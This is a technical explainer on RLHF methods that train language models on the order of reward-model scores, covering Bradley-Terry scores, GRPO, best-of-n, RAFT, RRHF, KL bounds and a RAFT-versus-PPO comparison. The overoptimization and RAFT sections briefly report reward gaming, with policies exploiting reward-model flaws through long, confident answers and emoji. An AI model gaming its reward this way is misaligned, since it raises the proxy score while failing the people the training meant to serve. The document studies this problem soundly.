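# Training language models on the order of reward-model scores: ranking losses and fine-tuning on top-ranked responses

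## What a reward model's scores mean and what their order keeps

A large language model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then shape how it responds through post-training, and a standard technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Most RLHF methods use the numerical values of the scores. A smaller family of methods samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains the language model using only their order. Whether this discards noise or useful information depends on what the scores mean.

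### From comparisons to scores

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a conditional distribution, meaning that for each prompt $x$, it gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Responses are sampled from this distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The *reference policy* is the model as it was before this stage of training, usually already fine-tuned on example answers.

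The raw material of a reward model is a pile of judgments of the form "this response is better than that one". To turn them into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends on the gap between the two scores:

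$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73 percent, a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from this formula. For each labelled pair, with $y_c$ the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one rejected, the loss is

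$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead.

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. This means Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. A score of 3.1 is neither good nor bad in itself, and it need not indicate the same quality on two different prompts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this result as a proposition and accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

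This freedom to add a constant to all of a prompt's scores does no harm when comparisons stay within one prompt, but it can matter a lot when someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest scores overall. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested what the per-prompt constant contributes. They kept the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of human-rated responses, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction changed no ranking within any prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell most for a model trained only on pairwise preferences. So the constant carried information about which prompts had good answers, although the loss does not guarantee that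 it will.

Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scored one wins. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that with enough comparisons a neural reward model converges to the true scores up to an additive constant. But the error bound has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is the probability that one response beats the other, so the guarantee is weak for lopsided pairs. Comparisons fix small gaps fairly well but barely constrain large ones, because the loss on a correctly ordered pair is already tiny when the gap is large. At a gap of 7 the loss is below 0.001, and getting the gap right instead of making it 5 or 12 barely changes it.

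### Four responses to one prompt

Take four responses, A to D, that a policy gives to a single prompt.

| Response | Score | Rank | Length-normalized log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| B | 2.9 | 2 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | −1.0 |
| D | −7.0 | 4 | −1.5 |

The last column gives the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to each response, divided by the number of tokens so that long responses don't look improbable because of their length. Values nearer zero mean more likely text. By this measure, B is the most likely, followed by C, A and D. This order differs from the reward model's, so there is a mismatch for training to correct.

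Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that A beats B about 55 percent of the time, close to a coin toss, while A beats C about 94 percent of the time and C beats D 99.9 percent of the time. The comparison data barely constrain gaps as large as the 7.4 between C and D, because $p(1-p)$ is about four hundred times smaller for that pair than for A and B. D is very probably the worst response, but it is much less certain whether its score should be −7.0 or −2.0.

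### How PPO and GRPO use the magnitudes

Mainstream RLHF has two aims, to raise the score and to keep the policy near the reference policy. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of how much likelier each has become on a log scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability mass and doubles the rest has moved ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The standard objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, which makes $\beta$ a price in score units per nat: multiply every score by ten, leave $\beta$ alone, and drift becomes ten times cheaper.

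Even a perfect optimizer of that objective would depend on the size of the scores. The objective's solution, which Lambert derives, gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, training would raise A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 1.2 and relative to D's by a factor of about 24,000. If D's score were −2.0, the second factor would be about 160, even though the order of the four responses would be the same.

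In practice developers approach the optimum by *policy gradient*: they sample a response, then change the parameters to make it likelier or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the expectation with a second trained network, the value function, which predicts the outcome token by token. The advantage compares the actual score, less a KL penalty, with that prediction. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it is a set distance from 1. Clipping limits the step, but the advantage still reflects the full size of the score. Multiplying every score by the same constant may be harmless when there is no KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran most of their PPO experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward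 Model Overoptimization* without one, and they expected such rescaling to make no difference because their optimizer, Adam, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. That insensitivity does not protect against an uneven stretch of the scores, one that moves D much more than A.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and sets each response's advantage to its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them all by a positive constant therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, but stretching the scores unevenly changes them. For A to D, the mean is −0.15, the standard deviation is 4.10, and the advantages are 0.79, 0.74, 0.13 and −1.67. If the reward model had given D −1.0 instead of −7.0, the order would be the same, but the advantages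 would be 1.02, 0.90, −0.55 and −1.36. C's advantage is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so GRPO makes C more likely in the first and less likely in the second, although only D's score changed.

The spread of the scores also affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when scores vary little under the initial policy, gradient-based maximization of the RLHF objective takes a long time to achieve a given gain in true quality. Training could therefore be slow even with a reward model that orders every response correctly, if its scores are too close together.

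### What the order keeps

Suppose each score $r_i$ for one prompt is replaced by $h(r_i)$, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Since $h(r_i) > h(r_j)$ exactly when $r_i > r_j$, the order of the scores stays the same. A method whose update depends on the scores only through their order therefore produces the same update. The function can be a shift, a positive rescaling, an exponential or something with no formula, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, such a method treats the scores 3.1, 2.9, 0.4 and −7.0 the same as 100, 3, 2.99 and 2.98.

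The simplest example is *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A finer-grained example is the *within-prompt quantile*, the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score below a given response. Estimating it for each of A to D from the other three samples gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Balashankar and colleagues use a version that compares a response with the reference policy's responses and counts ties as half. They call it the calibrated reward and prove that strictly increasing transformations of the scores do not change it. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) bases a training objective on a nearly identical quantity and counts this invariance as an advantage because reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards.

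The guarantee has three conditions, all easy to break. First, the function must be strictly increasing. A reward model that caps its scores at 2.5, for example, ties A and B. Second, the comparisons must stay within one prompt, for the reason the *Poolwise* experiment illustrates. Third, nothing with its own scale can be added to the scores before sorting. If a developer first subtracts a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ from each score, and training has raised A's log-probability by 3 nats more than B's, A loses 0.3 relative to B. That is more than its lead of 0.2, so B ranks first. If the original scores were ten times larger, A would still rank first, so with the penalty the ranking depends on the scores' magnitude.

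Errors in a reward model fall into two kinds. A *monotone distortion* stretches or shifts the scores for a prompt but leaves their order correct, so using only the order removes it completely. A *misordering* puts a worse response above a better one, and this error remains when only the order is used. For example, if the model scores response A highest when B is better, best-of-n picks A under any rescaling that preserves the order.

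Reward models often misorder responses. The one that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained for their experiments in *RAFT* agreed with the human choice on 75.48 percent of validation pairs, and some of the disagreement on the remaining quarter must come from noise in the labels. Many of the disputed pairs are presumably close in quality. Sun and colleagues base their analysis on the assumption that annotators err more often the closer two responses are in quality, and confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm. The size of the score gap would be useful for such pairs, since the gap of 0.2 between A and B is the reward model's only sign that either could be better. Keeping only the order discards that gap, so the preference for A over B appears as certain as the preference for C over D.

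The harm from a misordering also depends on the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient for a simplified policy on a single prompt and find that a wrong score has a negligible effect if the initial policy almost never gives the response. A wrongly low score can even help if it falls on a mediocre but likely response on which training would otherwise stall. These results concern methods that use score magnitudes and do not transfer directly to a ranking loss. In best-of-n, a misordering matters only if it changes which response ranks first, so swapping C and D has no effect, but moving D to the top does.

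### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises. The *gold reward* is a better measure, held out from training and used to judge the result. *Overoptimization* occurs when further optimization still raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy only approximates the goal. For instance, the policy may have learned that long, confident answers score well whether or not they help anyone.

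Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n. Under both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

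Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so no monotone distortion can have affected its result. If the proxies had put every prompt's responses in the gold order, the best of $n$ by proxy would also have been the best of $n$ by gold, and a larger $n$ could never have lowered the expected gold reward. A larger $n$ did lower it, so misordering alone is enough to produce overoptimization. It remains an open question how much of the overoptimization seen with PPO and GRPO comes from misordering, which would also affect a training method that uses only the order, and how much comes from distorted magnitudes, which would not.

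Training can use the order in three ways. Filtering methods such as RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tune the policy on only the top-ranked responses, treating them as example answers. A ranking loss, as in RRHF (2023), uses the whole list and trains the policy to give better-ranked responses higher likelihood. A rank-based policy gradient works like GRPO but computes each response's advantage from its rank, as Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) propose in *GOPO*.

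## Sampling and ranking the responses

Before training starts, a developer must decide whose responses to rank, how many to collect for each prompt, how varied they should be, and what to do when two scores are equal or nearly so. These decisions limit what any later filter or loss can achieve, because even a perfect ranking of four poor answers has a poor answer at the top. The basic experiments date from 2023 and used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has returned to how many responses to sample and which to keep.

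### Whose responses

The responses usually come from the policy itself, but a ranked list can also include responses from other language models or from people. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared several mixtures of these sources. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each prompt comes with two responses and a human judgment of which is better. They started from three models: LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that was; and Alpaca-sft, which is Alpaca further fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses.

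In one condition they ranked only the dataset's two responses. In others they added four responses from the starting model, generated using methods such as diverse beam search, which builds several likely responses in parallel and penalizes similarity between them. The same reward model ranked the responses and scored the trained policies on new prompts. Its scores here are mostly negative, and higher is better.

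| Starting model | Score before training | Responses ranked | Average score in the lists | Average best score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | dataset's two | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | −1.89 | dataset's two and four of its own | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | dataset's two | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | dataset's two and four of its own | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
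| Alpaca | −1.18 | four of its own | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | dataset's two | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | dataset's two and four of its own | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |

When trained on the dataset's responses alone, all three models end at a reward score of −1.31, wherever they began. This is a large gain for LLaMA but a loss for Alpaca, which already wrote responses that scored higher than the dataset's. Adding Alpaca's own diverse-beam samples brings it to −1.02. LLaMA gains nothing from its own samples because they are too poor to raise the best score in the lists of responses.

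The last two columns show that the trained policy's average score is close to the average of the best scores in each prompt's list, rather than the average of all the scores. The policy's average and the average best score differ by at most 0.08 across the ten settings in which Yuan and colleagues did all their sampling once, from the starting model or the dataset. This is probably because the RRHF loss includes a term for imitating the top-ranked response, so the policy learns to produce in one attempt roughly what best-of-n finds in several. A developer can therefore estimate the result before training by averaging the best scores. The estimate is rough because Yuan and colleagues cut test responses off after the first turn of dialogue but left training responses whole, and it applies only to the proxy reward.

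Training on a stronger model's responses can help a weaker model. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, which initially scored −1.23 on their own reward model. Training on its own top-ranked responses raised its score to 0.210, and training instead on those of the larger LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.739. Lambert notes that there is still no established best practice for mixing responses from several models. One risk is that the stronger model wins on nearly every prompt. The ranking then mostly reflects which model wrote each response, and the policy learns little about which of its own answers are better.

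### How many responses, and how varied

In their main tests of $n$, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the best of $n$ responses to each prompt, over repeated rounds. The model began with an average score of 0.772 and ended at 2.180 with $n = 8$, 2.251 with $n = 16$ and 2.329 with $n = 32$. They explain the shrinking benefit with a standard bound. Suppose the scores for a prompt have mean $\mu$ and lie in an interval of width $B$. Then for any $t > 0$,

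$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i r_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i r_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t r_i}\big] \;\le\; n\, e^{t\mu + t^2B^2/8}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second replaces the largest of $n$ positive terms with their sum, and the third is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits how far a bounded quantity can stray from its mean. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ gives

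$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i\big] \;\le\; \mu + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n}.$$

The square root of $\ln n$ grows very slowly, from 1.44 for 8 responses to 1.86 for 32 and 2.63 for 1,000. But the bound is only an upper limit, and actual gains need not follow it. In the RAFT results, doubling from 8 to 16 responses gained 0.071, and doubling from 16 to 32 gained slightly more, 0.078. Returns diminished only per added response, because the second doubling added twice as many responses as the first.

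Training time grew more slowly than $n$. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, training took 5 hours with $n = 8$ and 7.05 hours with $n = 32$, partly because the run with larger samples needed fewer rounds. Human judges compared the two resulting models on 100 prompts and preferred the $n = 32$ model on 40 and the $n = 8$ model on 24, with 36 ties. This agrees with the scores, though the sample was small. A larger $n$ also tends to move the policy further from the reference policy.

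A higher sampling temperature makes the responses more varied by choosing less likely tokens more often. With $n = 8$, Dong and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.7, 0.85 and 1.0. Before training, the best of eight responses scored much higher at low temperature, averaging 3.41, 2.91 and 2.48, but the trained models scored almost the same as each other, at 2.198, 2.180 and 2.143. At 0.7, the trained model scored far below the best-of-$n$ average from before training, so the close match in RRHF does not always occur. Dong and colleagues saw a large gap between training and test scores at 0.7 and suggest that higher temperatures may generalize better.

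The higher temperature also left the model with more varied language. Raising $n$ to 32 at temperature 1.0 more than made up for the lost score, giving 2.294. They advise using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensible text and compensating with a larger $n$. Lambert lists temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 and 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as common settings.

Whether sampling more responses helps depends on how training uses the responses below the top-ranked one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses, raising the likelihood of the better one relative to the worse. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring of $n$ responses with the lowest-scoring. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five samples, earlier work had reported a length-corrected win rate of 48.2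 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. Xiao and colleagues got 42.0 percent with 400 samples.

In most of the researchers' tests, training worked better when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average than when it was the lowest-scoring one. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they take as a sign of overfitting. Presumably the worst of 400 responses is so bad that the model learns nothing useful from telling it apart from a good one.

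Finding a response two standard deviations below the mean requires the magnitudes of the scores, but the practical recipe needs only their order. It pairs the best of all $n$ responses with the worst of five drawn at random. With 400 samples this reached 49.1 percent, 0.9 points more than the five-sample result, for eighty times the sampling. Filtering methods avoid this problem because they never train on the bottom of the list, but a ranking loss over the whole list may still have it.

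A similar trade-off arises one step earlier, when developers use best-of-n to build the comparisons that train a reward model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $n$ makes each comparison clearer but concentrates the data on fewer kinds of comparison. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, 2,048 comparisons with $n = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $n = 2$ but required twice as many generated responses. They recommend a large $n$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint.

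Their theory also bears on what magnitudes mean. Suppose the best of $n$ responses faces a rival drawn independently from the same model, and there are no ties. The Bradley–Terry loss then leads to the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution that the responses come from. When no single response is very probable, this is approximately $(n-1)\ln F(x,y)$ plus a constant, where $F$ is the within-prompt quantile. The order is correct, but the gaps depend on $n$. Building the data with $n = 5$ instead of $n = 2$ makes every gap about four times as large, although no response has become better or worse.

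### Which responses to keep

On mathematics problems the score is often just right or wrong, and developers can keep all the correct responses. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT, trained only on correct answers, performs surprisingly close to more elaborate reinforcement learning methods. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for samples that come from a slightly older policy. On a small Llama model it averaged 27.6 percent accuracy, against 24.2 percent for Reinforce, a policy-gradient method that also lowers the probability of wrong answers. The paper attributes the difference to crude negative signals, because a wrong final answer does not show which part of the reasoning failed.

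Correct responses also differ in quality, because faulty reasoning can reach a right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) adds a filter that uses a second model's scores for each reasoning step and favours samples whose step scores agree with whether the final answer is correct. RAFT++ performed better with this filter than without it, at both four and eight samples per prompt. Filtering the correct responses accounted for most of the benefit. Ranking correct and incorrect responses in one list worked less well, probably because wrong solutions often contain many sound steps that raise their average step score.

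### Ranking within a prompt and across prompts

Lambert describes selecting training examples by taking either the top response for each prompt or the highest-scoring responses in the whole batch. These two methods can give very different results. Suppose responses A to D answer a hard prompt and responses E to H answer an easy one.

| Prompt | Scores | Scores after lowering the easy prompt's by 4 |
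|---|---|---|
| Easy (E, F, G, H) | 5.2, 4.9, 4.5, 3.6 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 |
| Hard (A, B, C, D) | 3.1, 2.9, 0.4, −7.0 | 3.1, 2.9, 0.4, −7.0 |

If there is room for two examples, selecting within each prompt keeps E and A, while selecting across the batch keeps E and F and gives the policy no example for the hard prompt. If there is room for four, selecting across the batch keeps every response to the easy prompt, including the worst, H, and still drops A, the best response to the hard prompt.

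In the last column, every score for the easy prompt is 4 lower. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both sets of scores, but selection across the batch now keeps A and B and drops every response to the easy prompt. Selection within each prompt still keeps E and A.

For this reason, Dong and colleagues call comparison across prompts "meaningless" for their reward model and rank responses within each prompt. They add that where scores are comparable, ranking across prompts uses samples more efficiently, because a developer can generate one response for each of many prompts and keep the best. Scores are comparable if, for example, they record whether an answer is correct. The *Poolwise* experiment suggests that scores from preference-trained reward models may be partly comparable too, but selecting across prompts can still leave out the prompts on which the policy most needs examples.

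Easy prompts can also be overrepresented in the training data when no scores are compared. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that this happens when every prompt gets the same number of samples and all correct responses are kept. If the policy solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, eight samples of each yield on average 7.2 correct responses for the first and 0.8 for the second. Keeping at most one correct response per prompt reduces the imbalance but does not remove it, because the harder problem would still yield none more than 40 percent of the time.

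### Ties and near-ties

Two responses can deserve the same score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes prompts with many equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Coarse scales also produce ties. To train a model called Wombat, Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate five responses per prompt from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They added up each response's ratings, so only 17 totals were possible. Even if every total were equally likely and the ratings independent, about 48 percent of prompts would have at least one tie.

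In RRHF's ranking loss, a pair of responses with tied scores contributes nothing, but best-of-n must still choose one response when the top scores tie. Many sorting routines return the first of several equal entries, so a list that always starts with one model's responses would favour that model. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias. When every response to a prompt ties, as when all are correct or all are wrong, their order contains no information. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models therefore remove such prompts in advance, often keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

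Near-ties are harder to handle because a ranking omits the size of the gap between two scores, even when it is only 0.2. Xiao and colleagues found that close pairs make poor training data. When the preferred response scored two standard deviations above the mean, the length-corrected win rate was 48.18 percent if the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the mean, but 34.63 percent if it scored one standard deviation above.

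A developer could discard pairs whose scores differ by less than, say, 0.5. This removes the pair A and B, but it makes the training data depend on score magnitudes again, because multiplying all scores by ten would bring the pair back. Requiring a gap of at least two ranks uses only the order, but it discards every pair of neighbours in the ranking, which includes C and D as well as A and B, even though the scores of C and D differ by 7.4.

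## Fine-tuning on the top-ranked responses

Fine-tuning on the top-ranked responses is ordinary supervised learning. The ranking only determines which responses the model is trained on.

### The RAFT loop

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, works in rounds. In each round, the developer

1. draws a batch of prompts and samples $n$ responses to each from the current policy;
2. scores the responses with the reward model and ranks them within each prompt;
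3. keeps the top response to each prompt and discards the other $n-1$;
4. fine-tunes the current policy on the kept responses, minimizing the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$;
5. starts again with the updated policy, until the average reward stops rising.

For the prompt with responses A to D, step 3 keeps A and drops the close runner-up B along with C and D.

Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round and made two passes over the kept responses in step 4. With $n = 32$, each round generated 65,536 responses and kept 2,048, and training converged in 10 to 12 rounds. Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning happen separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. PPO usually needs four: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

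The separation also lets a developer read the training data before using it. In an early experiment, the reward model wrongly favoured responses containing emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon used both throughout its answers. Ranking cannot correct this kind of error, because the reward model puts the responses in the wrong order. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the language of the filtered data quickly became less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected responses.

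The loss in step 4 is lowest when the policy matches the distribution that the kept responses come from. Each round therefore trains the policy to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling from the policy that began the round. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds with $n = 8$ would produce best-of-64, because the best of eight group winners is the best of all 64 responses. Three rounds would produce best-of-512, and repeating the loop indefinitely would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Dong and colleagues give the same solution for their objective, expected reward with no KL penalty. In practice, the imitation is imperfect because each round trains briefly on a few thousand examples.

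### How far a filter moves the policy

The KL divergence between a round's target and the policy that began it depends only on how the filter treats within-prompt quantiles. Let $u$ be a response's quantile, and suppose that no two responses tie. A response sampled from the reference policy is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, $n u^{n-1}$. The reference policy's own density is 1 everywhere, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the factor by which best-of-$n$ multiplies a response's probability:

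$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y \mid x) = n\,u^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The second integral equals $-1/n$, by integration by parts. For $n = 8$ the result is 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats.

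*Top-fraction filtering* keeps the share $a$ of responses with the highest quantiles. It multiplies the probability of every response with a quantile above $1-a$ by $1/a$ and sets the rest to zero. The logarithm of this factor is the same for every kept response, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/a)$, or 2.08 nats for $a = 1/8$. This KL divergence and the one for best-of-$n$ are special cases of a formula that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove for any reweighting by quantile in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Their formula also gives the win rate, the chance that a selected response outranks one from the reference policy, which is $n/(n+1)$ for best-of-$n$ and $1 - a/2$ for the top fraction.

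| Filter | Factor at $u = 0.5$ | at 0.8 | at 0.9 | at 1 | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.06 | 1.68 | 3.83 | 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
| Top 30 percent | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.20 | 85.0% |
| Best-of-21 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 2.55 | 21 | 2.09 | 95.5% |
| Top eighth | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2.08 | 93.8% |

Best-of-8 and the top eighth both keep one response in eight, but best-of-8 is the milder filter. With probability $(7/8)^8$, or about 34 percent, the best of eight random responses lies outside the policy's top eighth. As the pool grows, from the best 8 of 64 responses to the best 80 of 640, the selection follows the policy's true top eighth more closely, and the divergence approaches 2.08 nats. Dong and colleagues call $1/n$ the acceptance ratio, but a reader who took that to mean top-fraction filtering would overestimate the target's divergence by 0.875 nats when $n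 = 8$.

At equal KL divergence, best-of-$n$ has a higher win rate than top-fraction filtering, by 3.9 percentage points in the first pair of rows and 1.7 in the second. Top-fraction filtering discards responses below a cutoff and weights the rest equally, whereas best-of-$n$ gives the 99th percentile more weight than the 90th. Gui and colleagues prove that weighting responses by $e^{cu}$ gives the highest possible win rate for a given divergence, which determines the constant $c$. The win rate of best-of-$n$ is always within one percentage point of that optimum.

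The filters differ more when the divergence is taken in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference policy's responses instead of the filtered ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \ln n$ for best-of-$n$, or 4.92 nats for $n = 8$. For top-fraction filtering, the divergence is infinite because the filter excludes responses that the reference policy gives. A fine-tuned model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but top-fraction filtering still lowers the probability of average responses more than best-of-$n$ does.

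These formulas assume that the same response almost never appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, best-of-$n$ can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 8$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, that is 0.011 nats. The error is negligible for paragraph-length responses but might not be for one-word answers, which can have much higher probabilities.

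### RAFT against PPO

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on LLaMA-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They measured average reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and perplexity on held-out preferred responses from the dataset. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the text, and a large rise suggests that training has damaged the model's ability to model ordinary language. Both RAFT models below sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and $\beta$ is the weight of PPO's KL penalty.

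| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, $n = 8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, $n = 32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

The main comparison is between RAFT with $n = 32$ and PPO with $\beta = 0.1$. RAFT reached a higher reward (2.294 against 2.077) and a lower perplexity (4.031 against 4.156). Both methods surpassed the dataset's preferred responses, which scored 1.873 on the same reward model. RAFT with $n = 32$ was also faster, taking about 7 hours against about 8.7 for the quickest PPO run.

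GPT-4 and seven human experts then compared pairs of responses to 100 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that came first.

| Opponent of RAFT ($n = 32$) | Judge | RAFT better | PPO better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | GPT-4 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Human experts | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | GPT-4 | 69 | 28 | 3 |
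| PPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | Human experts | 44 | 32 | 24 |

RAFT did better in every comparison, but the human evaluation against the second PPO model is weak evidence that it is better. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five.

The training conditions were also unequal. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to update all the weights with PPO, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. RAFT updated all the weights. Using LoRA probably limited how much reward PPO could gain, though it may also have limited how much perplexity worsened. They did little tuning of PPO, trying three KL weights and two learning rates, and left its generation settings at the software's defaults.

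With $n = 8$, RAFT had better perplexity than the second PPO model but slightly lower reward. With $n = 32$, its responses were 22 percent longer than the main PPO model's, and judges may have favored the extra detail, although GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length. Dong and colleagues note that RAFT changes the model considerably in its first rounds and may not beat PPO when a developer wants only a slight change. RAFT had a better balance of reward and perplexity than PPO only once the reward passed 1.85.

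The experiment suggests that RAFT is practical for a laboratory with eight mid-range graphics processors. It provides little evidence about whether ignoring the size of the scores helped, because RAFT and PPO also differ in their loss and number of responses per prompt, and only PPO uses a value function. Dong and colleagues usually subtracted 4.82 from every score to keep PPO stable. Because RAFT selects responses by rank, this subtraction does not change which ones it selects. The researchers also tested both methods with noisy scores and with weaker reward models.

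### Filters that use a threshold

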